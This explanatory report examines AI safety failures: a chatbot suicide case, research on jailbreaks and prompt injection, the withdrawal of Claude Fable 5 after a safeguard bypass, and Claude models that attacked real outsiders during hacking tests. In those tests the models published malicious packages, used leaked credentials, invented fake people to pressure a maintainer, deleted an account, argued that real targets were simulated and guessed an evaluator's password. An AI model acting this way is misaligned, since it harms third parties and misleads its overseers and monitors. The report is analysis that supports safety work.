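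| Classifier that blocks unsafe replies | Yes, with errors | Yes, according to OpenAI | By itself, by underrating severity | Unclear |
| Tests using long conversations | Yes | Apparently not for GPT-4o | Not used | It could have exposed the weakness, not cured it |
| Pausing a chat after repeated flags | Probably | No | Not used | It would have interrupted the chats |
| Alerting a person about self-harm | Yes, at some cost to privacy | No sign of it in Adam's case | Not used | Possibly |
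| Parental controls | Yes | No | Not used | Only if his parents had switched them on |

The first two rows describe safeguards that OpenAI had but could not make reliable. The other rows describe product decisions that did not require a better model. None of the rows describes circumvention, because when a model's training breaks down, the safeguard has failed by itself.

To attribute the missing product safeguards to unwillingness, an investigator would also have to show what OpenAI knew and when. OpenAI had reason to worry by October 2024, when another family sued the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. But it has said only that it "learned over time" about the problem with long conversations. If that means before April 2025, the company knowingly offered a chatbot that a user could confide in for four hours a day, even though its safety training weakened with use. If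 it learned afterwards, the omission looks more like a mistake, although a test with long conversations might have caught it. Edelson PC alleges that internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises among users after May 2024, but it does so "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet prove.

OpenAI could test its explanation by running GPT-4o many times on Adam's final messages, with and without the earlier conversation. If the model responded safely only when the history was missing, the length or content of that history mattered. If it failed in both cases, the long conversation would do little to explain the most important reply in the case. Another set of runs could restore the 2022 guidelines to see whether changing the rules made a difference, though no replay could show whether a safer answer would have saved him.

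## Jailbreaks and prompt injection: safeguards nobody can yet make fully reliable

OpenAI partly blamed Adam Raine for disguising what he wanted from ChatGPT. Whether or not that is fair in his case, skilled people who set out to defeat an AI system's safeguards usually succeed eventually, and no developer has found a way to stop them all. Developers have a better claim to the excuse "we could not" here than for any other failure in AI safety.

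Jailbreaks come from the model's user and prompt injections from a third party, and the two are hard to stop for somewhat different reasons.

### One channel for orders and reading matter

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same form. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the problem with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL is a language for querying databases, and carelessly built websites used to let a visitor's text run as a database command. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database cannot treat the text as a command.

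A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the web page as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, with no separate input for data. A developer can mark the web page as data and train the model to put the developer's instructions above anything in the page. Both measures help, but the marking is only more text in the same sequence, and the training makes the model less likely to follow the wrong instructions but doesn't rule this out.

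Jailbreaks would remain a problem even if somebody solved this, because the user is entitled to give the model instructions. The difficulty there is coverage. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible messages just 20 tokens long is

100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰.

Nearly all of these are gibberish, but the meaningful ones are still far too many to list. A defender has to handle every harmful one correctly, because an attacker needs only one that gets through. Blocking known bad phrases achieves little because, as David C warns, there are endless ways to reword them. The developer also cannot block everything suspicious, because many dangerous requests look like ordinary ones from a chemist or a programmer.

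Experts are now fairly firm that the problem will not go away. David C writes that there is a "good chance" nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection, and in places says the risk can only be reduced, not mitigated. On jailbreaks, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust. These are expert judgements, not proofs, and Anthropic sells models, so it benefits if customers and regulators accept that no model can be perfect. The British agency has no such interest, and David C's conclusion that some systems should not use a language model at all goes against the interests of vendors. In any case, a developer claiming inability in 2026 has to show only that nobody could do it yet.

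### What happens when experts attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading AI systems in partnership with the companies that make them. Its staff pose as attackers and try to extract answers that the company's policies forbid. They look especially for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers systems from 2024 and 2025, the staff found one for every system they tested. The jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

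Testers have kept finding jailbreaks in newer models. The Decoder reports that in 2026 AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that it worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem. AISI also found universal jailbreaks for the next model in every round of testing before launch, according to OpenAI documentation cited in *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security vendor Penligent. OpenAI said it had reproduced and dealt with the specific attacks AISI reported.

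Public competitions have a similar result with many more attackers. AISI and the security company Gray Swan AI ran one in 2025 against AI agents. Andy Zou and colleagues, who wrote up the results, counted 1.8 million attempts on 22 agents, of which more than 60,000 made an agent break its rules. That is a success rate of only about 3.3%, which sounds respectable. But if each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance, somebody who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with a probability of

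1 − (1 − 0.033)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 97%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can ban a user long before the hundredth. But the calculation shows why a low failure rate per message is little reassurance unless somebody is also watching for repeated attempts.

Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection can perform much worse than the papers introducing them report. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The earlier tests had generally used fixed or weak attacks that ignored how the defence worked, whereas a real attacker would study it and adapt. An investigator therefore can't rely on the originally reported figure to judge whether a known stronger safeguard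 would have stopped an attack.

Greater capability alone does not seem to make models robust to attack. UK AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with how well they withstood attacks from the competition. It found an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the rest mostly to the effort companies put into developing and testing their defences.

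### Ten minutes or seven hours

A locksmith can open almost any front door, but some locks are still better than others, and a landlord still has to fit one. AI safeguards, like locks, can usefully be judged by how much work it takes to get past them.

AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. For the older system, an expert found and applied an already public weakness in 10 minutes. For the newer one, the testers had to invent a new universal jailbreak, which took more than seven hours of expert work, about 40 times as long. AISI links such progress to extra layers of defence, including better safety training, classifiers that monitor conversations as they happen, and more effort to find and repair jailbreaks quickly.

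The two systems were different products, which AISI does not name, so the comparison reflects differences between products as well as progress over time. But AISI also found large gaps among very recent systems. Some could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up, while others took specialists many hours. AISI says these gaps usually depend on how much effort a company has put into its defences and which of its systems it chooses to protect with its most advanced techniques.

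The best system available at a given date shows what was achievable then (an idea close to the legal standard called "state of the art"). Suppose two companies release similar models in the same month, and one withstands experts for seven hours while the other fails in ten minutes to a public method. Nobody yet knows how to make safeguards fully reliable, which explains why both models eventually fail but not why the second fails almost seven hours sooner. If the second company knew about the public method and could afford a better defence, it chose to accept the weakness.

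A few months of that gap may be excusable, because a competitor needs time to train its own classifier and adjust it to its users. A small developer may need longer. But companies that can afford to train a leading model can usually afford a filter for it.

Comparing different uses of one model rules out differences between companies as an explanation. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Its developer clearly knew how to make jailbreaking harder, but had done so for only one kind of harm.

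This is weaker evidence of unwillingness than it looks, because the same defence obstructs more legitimate users in some areas than in others. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a developer can block such requests aggressively and annoy hardly anyone. But security professionals do many of the same things as attackers, so blocking requests about hacking would obstruct their work. AISI accepts that categories with few benign uses may be easier to defend. It also found that coverage was uneven within a category, and that some systems answered certain malicious requests directly, without a jailbreak. Developers can't list every possible input, but that doesn't excuse missing the obvious ones.

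Davies found open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Users can easily remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any filters around it, and the developer cannot repair copies it no longer controls. The developer can therefore do little after releasing the weights, though it could have chosen not to release them.

AISI's report keeps the systems anonymous, so anyone who wants to hold a particular company responsible can learn that some developers are far behind but not which ones. The hours of expert effort also depend on the experts and on luck, so a difference between five hours and seven means little, but one between ten minutes and seven hours is too large to dismiss.

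### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, one safeguard bypass led to the withdrawal of a major commercial model. The dispute that followed shows how hard it is to say what a single jailbreak proves.

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that passed sensitive requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. These safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on them. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. The company and its outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding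 a universal jailbreak, although Anthropic disclosed at launch that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government that barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched the models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the concern was about a jailbreak, and later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities.

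Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that the vulnerabilities it exposed were few, minor, previously known and discoverable by other public models without any bypass. Perez summarises this reply as a claim that the bypass itself was already known, but Anthropic said that only about the vulnerabilities. The difference matters because if Anthropic had known of the bypass before launch and left it open, the cause would be a decision not to fix a particular gap. Whether the vulnerabilities were already known affects how much harm the bypass could do, but doesn't show whether Anthropic knew of the bypass.

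The June statement also omitted that in one case the model had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic added this in its later post. The company called the whole episode routine defensive work, in a borderline area that its classifiers blocked only out of caution. Yet in a separate description of the safeguards, Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities it expects Fable's classifiers to block. By the company's own rules, the bypass seems to have gone slightly beyond the safety margin. The practical harm still looks small, because every model Anthropic tried, including older and much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

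Some security experts denied that there had been a bypass at all. One, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), described the model's behaviour as the finding, fixing and testing that defenders do every day, and argued that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. If that is right, the safeguard the government wanted could not be provided without making the model less useful to the people protecting computer systems. This is a reasonable claim of inability, but it applies to blocking all such work, not to catching the exploit code.

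The government never published its reasons, but the best argument for acting is that Fable and Mythos were the same model. If outsiders could get past Fable's safeguards within three days, however harmlessly, they might soon find a more serious way through. Restricting foreigners was an odd response to that worry, since Americans can use a jailbreak too.

Evidence also suggests that the Amazon method was not the only one that worked. The firm 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, was trying its collection on Fable when the shutdown interrupted the work. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable on the first day, and gives counts of 130 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8. The drop of more than 90% from Opus 4.7 to Fable favours Anthropic overall, but 11 is a minimum and the count doesn't measure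 how dangerous the answers were. Anthropic also may not have been able to know about all 11, because a firm that buys jailbreaks may keep some of them private.

Not every reported jailbreak was real. When another researcher claimed one within days of the launch, Anthropic examined the examples and said that Fable had not produced some of the outputs. The rest contained only general information already public, according to Kovacs in SecurityWeek.

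Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in the Amazon report. By the company's figures, it blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the terms of its return a "fragile truce".

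The repair took less than three weeks, which shows that Anthropic was technically able to block this technique. It does not show that Anthropic could have done so before launch, because the company would have had to anticipate one particular way round its classifiers out of an unlimited number. One might infer earlier ability from xAI's quick restrictions on Grok, since xAI needed only to anticipate that people would ask an image tool to undress someone. Once Amazon had pointed out the technique, blocking it was ordinary engineering, though it made Anthropic's product somewhat more irritating to use.

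The repair did not solve the general problem. In the same post that announced the new classifier, Anthropic said it expected people to find more jailbreaks, many of them minor and some harmful. It also announced round-the-clock monitoring of its main reporting channels and a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks.

Such a programme is useful only if the developer acts on the reports. On 5 December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item, relayed a security researcher's complaint that a bypass of the company's chatbots still worked and that Anthropic did not answer emails about it. The researcher had described several such methods in July. This is one person's allegation, and even a company that reads every report may judge some of them too minor to fix. But if the complaint is accurate and the bypass is serious, the fact that perfect security is impossible doesn't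 excuse the failure to act, because a developer can keep track of reported attacks even if it can't predict every new one.

### The decision to release anyway

Anthropic released Fable knowing that somebody would probably jailbreak it, and said so at the time. It told Fortune (2026) that it expected to keep improving the safeguards after launch but wanted to make the model generally available, safely, "as soon as we could". Nobody could have given Fable perfect safeguards, but Anthropic chose to release it when it could have waited, or kept it for trusted partners as it had done with the first Mythos model in April.

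There is a good case for that choice. If release required perfect resistance, no developer could release a capable model, and the public would avoid the risks but also lose the benefits. Fable also helps people who find and repair faults in software. Anthropic argues that layered defences make serious jailbreaks slow and expensive enough for its monitoring to catch them. Partly to help catch them, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days, against some customers' wishes.

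AISI argues more generally that a safeguard is valuable even if it only delays misuse. Any given level of AI capability gets cheaper to build over time, so dangerous abilities will spread whatever the leading companies do. Strong safeguards on the most capable models lengthen the time between when defenders can use an ability and when criminals can get it cheaply. During that time, which AISI calls an adaptation buffer, people can repair software and governments can prepare. The argument depends on the length of the delay, so it does little to support a system whose safeguards fail in ten minutes, and it assumes that people use the time to prepare.

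The claim that other models can already do the same thing needs more care. It was central to Anthropic's defence of Fable, and Anthropic has since built it into a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and has four components: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily they can find it. If the first component is zero, the whole rating is zero. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

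It is sensible to judge a single incident by how much the bypass gives attackers beyond what they already have. The same test works less well as a rule for deciding whether to release a model, because every company's existing products become part of the baseline that the next company can use to justify its own release. If five developers each release a model slightly more dangerous than the others' last one, each can truthfully say that it added little danger. A company whose model had just been withdrawn over a jailbreak also had an interest in a scale that would rate that jailbreak low, although its competitors and customers can object while the scale is still a draft.

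Some decisions around a release do not depend on what is technically possible. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that in September 2026 Anthropic kept a later model, Mythos 5.1, out of AISI's pre-release testing. Ticong asks why, since Anthropic had let AISI test Mythos 5 even while access to that model was restricted. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but it cannot have been a technical limit in the model's defences, because outside testing was available and Anthropic had used it before.

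Developers can guard against prompt injection without making the model itself reliable, by limiting what a deceived model is able to do. David C treats a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that strangers can trick into misusing its authority. He recommends controlling the actions the system can take with ordinary software, which works the same way every time. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads something from an outside party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to open a company's confidential files, because the stranger can't.

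EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that involved instructions hidden in an email. Nobody in 2025 could guarantee that Copilot would ignore such instructions. Whether Microsoft could have separated the reading of outside email from access to private data, without ruining the product, is a different question and mostly one of design.

Limits on permissions make an assistant less useful, since people want one that can read an invoice and pay it without asking before every step. But the limits need not cover every step. A developer could let the model read the invoice and prepare the payment, then have separate software check the recipient against a list and ask the user to approve anyone new. The model might still believe a forged invoice. If the developer omits that check and the model pays a stranger, the developer was unable to stop the model from being fooled, but it chose to let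 the model send the money.

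## Claude models that attacked real targets during security tests

During security tests in 2026, Claude models attacked outside people and organisations. Testers had asked them to break into practice targets, and when those proved too hard or stopped working, the models moved on to real ones. Nobody had tricked them into doing so. Two sets of incidents became public within a week of each other. Anthropic found one in its own records, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) interrupted the other while it was happening.

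The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. Anthropic and UK AISI both ran them without the developers' cyber classifiers, because a filter that blocks hacking would hide how well a model can hack. The models could also reach the real internet, which was a mistake in Anthropic's tests and deliberate in UK AISI's.

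### Four incidents behind a false statement

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, and Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three. A fourth incident, from January, turned up in August in records that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

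The same outside partner had built all the exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, which a configuration error had made false. They also didn't specify which systems a model was allowed to attack. The four incidents differed a good deal:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its practice target. It tried to end the exercise, but a second error, in Anthropic's own test software, stopped the command from working. The model tried seven more times to give up. It also broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.
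- Claude Opus 4.7, in four separate runs, attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In the worst run it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It went looking for the target, decided that the internet was a replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.
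- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security firms inspecting new packages, but one leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that firm's live database.

### Open access at the British institute

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs by seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the 17 actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

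In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It invented several people to press him to accept the code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer objected, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to add the code again. Nobody approved the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm, though it concedes that in several cases this depended on human vigilance.

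The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

Some of these prompts also mistakenly prohibited using the network that the intended solution required, so a model could carry out that solution only by disobeying. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with such instructions, according to XenoSpectrum. But agents also attacked outsiders in some runs with sound instructions, so the faulty prompts don't fully explain the attacks.

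Anthropic's first comment, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), emphasized the testing, citing the need to discuss "how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents". Semafor acknowledged that the agents were doing the offensive work asked of them, but pointed out that Anthropic's own constitution says Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive".

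### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

On 30 July, Anthropic called its own incidents closer to operational failures. In their chains of thought, the models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, and the company accepted that the models believed this. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two problems in the models.

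Anthropic set out its detailed case on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The two problems it identifies are biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, where a model pursues its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that it had drawn overly strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude had written.

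Fresh copies of Mythos 5 reviewed what the model had seen during the PyPI incident, one item at a time and without the history. They judged that 79% of the items came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its steps. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the fresh copies had to answer a direct question, while the original was working on something else and did not address whether the systems were real in 27% of its steps. The original had also read a prompt stating that it had no internet access, which gave it a reasonable basis for suspecting a simulation.

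The model's change over time is harder to excuse. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, the figure had fallen to near zero, although the model had since seen plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet.

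Mythos 5 also gave inconsistent answers. When it admitted that harm was possible and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Telling it that the operators would not read its answer raised the rate at which it acknowledged possible harm from 13% to 27%. Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal states also suggested unspoken doubt, but these tools can produce false findings, and the company treats their results as weak evidence.

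The evidence suggests that Mythos 5's conclusions depended on what it was trying to do at least as much as on what it had seen. This doesn't prove that the model knew the truth and lied, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

The UK AISI incident helps to rule out the more innocent explanation that the false statement about internet access was the whole problem. In that test, the internet was deliberately open and nobody had told the agents to avoid it, but Mythos 5 still described the people it targeted as simulated "personas".

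### Replaying an incident

The most useful evidence came from replay experiments, because they do not depend on a model's account of itself. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a point in the record just before the model did something harmful.
2. Change one thing the model has read, such as a clue about whether the target is real, and leave the rest alone.
3. Let the model continue from there. In longer replays another model plays the outside world and makes up plausible responses, so that nothing reaches the real internet.
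4. Repeat this many times, with and without the change.
5. Compare how often the model attacks in each condition. A further model usually does the classifying.

Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its package. When Anthropic added signs that the system was real, the share of replays in which the model noted this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when it was told outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it searched for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

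Mythos 5 was also more likely to stop if it had just been reminded that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. The model's recent activity seems to have outweighed the instruction, which is worrying in a system that works alone for hours.

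The research model responded to different evidence. In the original incident it had backed away from a company it recognised as real, which looked reassuring, but when Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, it backed away only 5.5% of the time. If every further stretch of ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions with a probability of

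1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 43%.

But if the model tends to make the same decision each time, it might never stop, and Anthropic doesn't know which possibility is closer to the truth. Replacing the company's name with an invented one cut the rate to zero. Adding a statement that the situation was real to the model's reasoning raised the rate to 100%.

Anthropic reran the episode with an added instruction that this model could end a broken exercise without penalty. The model always ended the exercise within four turns of finding its target dead.

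Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real, so adding a record that showed an established business made little difference. The model acted against the company in about 69% of unedited replays and 67% of those with the record. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero.

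The three models therefore attacked for somewhat different reasons. A clearer statement of what was authorised would probably have protected Opus 4.7's victim. The research model needed either to recognise that its targets were real or to have a way to abandon the task. Mythos 5 continued despite much evidence that would have stopped a careful person.

UK AISI ran an even stricter test of Mythos 5, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They also removed misleading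 words such as "persona" from every version, so even the version without clarifications was more accurate than the summary Mythos 5 had originally worked from.

With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 of 25 replays. A model that attacked 88% of the time would do that in only about 4% of such sets of 25, so the true rate is probably higher than 88%. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays, which is a lot for such a plain instruction. However, the sample is too small to give a precise rate, and testers would normally put such an instruction in the prompt rather than a summary.

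This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a flat statement stopped the upload, but the position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the output the model had just read, while UK AISI's clarifications were in a long summary that the model then worked from for up to 50 turns. The incidents also differed, and a summary of many hours of work on one plan may itself encourage a model to continue with that plan.

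Järviniemi and colleagues also interrupted Mythos 5 to question it. After about four clarifications, it usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models they compared often did the same. The finding depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between answer and behaviour.

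Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer wasn't real were often poor. It took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that he was an AI, although many human programmers keep one. It argued that a proper exercise would never rely on attacking a stranger, so this stranger must be part of the exercise. It treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. The researchers listed 15 such arguments, and all of them favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, whereas incompetent reasoning should sometimes produce errors in the other direction.

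### Better training or better test-spotting?

Both organisations then built new simulated exercises to see whether other models would behave the same way. Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity or deceiving somebody, while the British figures include only attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider, the last stage of the attack.

| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code (UK AISI) |
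|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not reported | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 32% |

The different measures partly explain why Opus 5 scored 31% in one column and 1% in the other. Anthropic's simulations also used a model that tried to provoke bad behaviour, so its figures are not estimates of what happens in ordinary use. Still, Mythos 5 had by far the worst score in both columns.

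The organisations disagree about why the newer Claude models did better. As XenoSpectrum summarises their October reports, Anthropic thinks improved alignment training may have contributed, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the newer models recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, and that newer Claude models did so far more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects an alignment test might behave worse when it doesn't suspect one.

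Anthropic has some direct evidence that training helps. It took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training, gave it more exercises in respecting limits, and compared it with the finished Mythos 5. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the copy with the extra exercises averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning and the finished model about 4.1. Because both models developed from the same copy, this is a better comparison than one between two separate products. But the scores also came from simulated tests, so the extra training might have taught the model to recognise a test as well as to reason more fairly. UK AISI's doubt seems reasonable until somebody measures both effects.

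Simulation can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that correctly concludes that its target is fake may attack it when it would not attack a real one. In Anthropic's exercises, every model that did something severely harmful had correctly described at least part of the environment as fake. UK AISI had the same problem with GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

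A model can attack less often in tests when it recognises an alignment test and more often when it recognises a simulation, and both effects may occur in the same experiment. Researchers at UK AISI argue that a model's bad behaviour shouldn't be excused because it said it was in a simulation, since Mythos 5 said the same while attacking a real person. That is a good rule for safety testers, but it doesn't make the measured attack rates easier to interpret.

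One problem with replaying one model's record with another is that the second model starts from a history of actions it might never have taken. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time at the decision point in Mythos 5's PyPI run, but almost never at the corresponding point in the research model's run. Testing it on the first record alone would have made it look thoroughly safe.

Even when a model doesn't attack, the reason may not be reassuring. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 didn't attack in the British exercises, their reasoning mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account. GPT-5.5's score of zero might therefore rise if it became more capable or the obstacles were smaller.

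### Which safeguards would have caught it

Proper isolation would have prevented all four Anthropic incidents, whatever was wrong with the models, because they could not have reached outside systems. Anthropic still holds this after changing its diagnosis, and calls the configuration error the proximate cause. This is compatible with the finding that the models' reasoning was biased, since the incidents required both the open connection and the models' behaviour. A model that respected the limits of its task would have left other people's systems alone even with an open connection.

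Anthropic also ran its existing safeguards over the records. The cyber classifiers sold with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth, but they would have done so almost as soon as they processed the instructions for a hacking exercise, so they would have blocked the test too. This is good evidence that a member of the public would struggle to run such an attack through Fable, but it doesn't much help a tester who needs the classifiers off.

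A second safeguard, the automatic checker in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, judges each action before the model takes it. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that attack looked so much like a normal exercise. In a few replays with the checker on, Mythos 5 often looked for a way round the denials, but it made only simple changes, and Anthropic thinks the checker would mostly have stopped it.

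The worst result came from a monitor that reads records after the event. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. When Anthropic hid the chain of thought from the monitor, the figure rose to about 50%. However, the same monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it was doing. A developer therefore probably needs one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that doesn't.

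After the incidents, Anthropic built new monitors that can stop a run in progress, and they reliably catch this behaviour. That doesn't show that Anthropic could have had equally good monitors in January.

### Misaligned, but not escaped

The models were misaligned, but they didn't circumvent anything, because no working barrier stood in their way. UK AISI says no model escaped its sandbox, and the agents there used a connection that staff had given them. Anthropic's models used one that staff had left open by accident. If Anthropic's incidents counted as escapes, an investigator might recommend stronger sandboxes and overlook that nobody had checked the existing one for open connections.

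The models did circumvent other people's safeguards, including passwords and the checks that websites use to keep out automated accounts. But that doesn't explain why the models were free to attack the websites.

UK AISI reported in August that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems. But according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic later examined eight other runs and found that Mythos 5 had repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six of them. Neither organisation has reported that the guesses got the model out, but they are closer to attempted circumvention than anything in the August report.

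### An error and an old decision

Under the four questions, the missing isolation in Anthropic's tests counts as a mistake. A workable safeguard was available, since keeping a test machine off the internet is ordinary engineering. The people responsible thought it was in place and told the models so. It failed because of a configuration error, and a correctly isolated environment would have kept the models from reaching real targets.

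Calling the gap a mistake does not excuse it. The early version of Opus 4.6 left the exercise in January by the same route that the research model later used, so the gap stayed open between the two incidents. A routine attempt to reach an outside website from the test machine would presumably have revealed it. Anthropic had records of the January incident but did not discover it until August, after another company's disclosure prompted a search.

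The models' training is a separate safeguard. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. It gave one version tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewarded it only for accepting failure. It trained the other without those tasks, and that version learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

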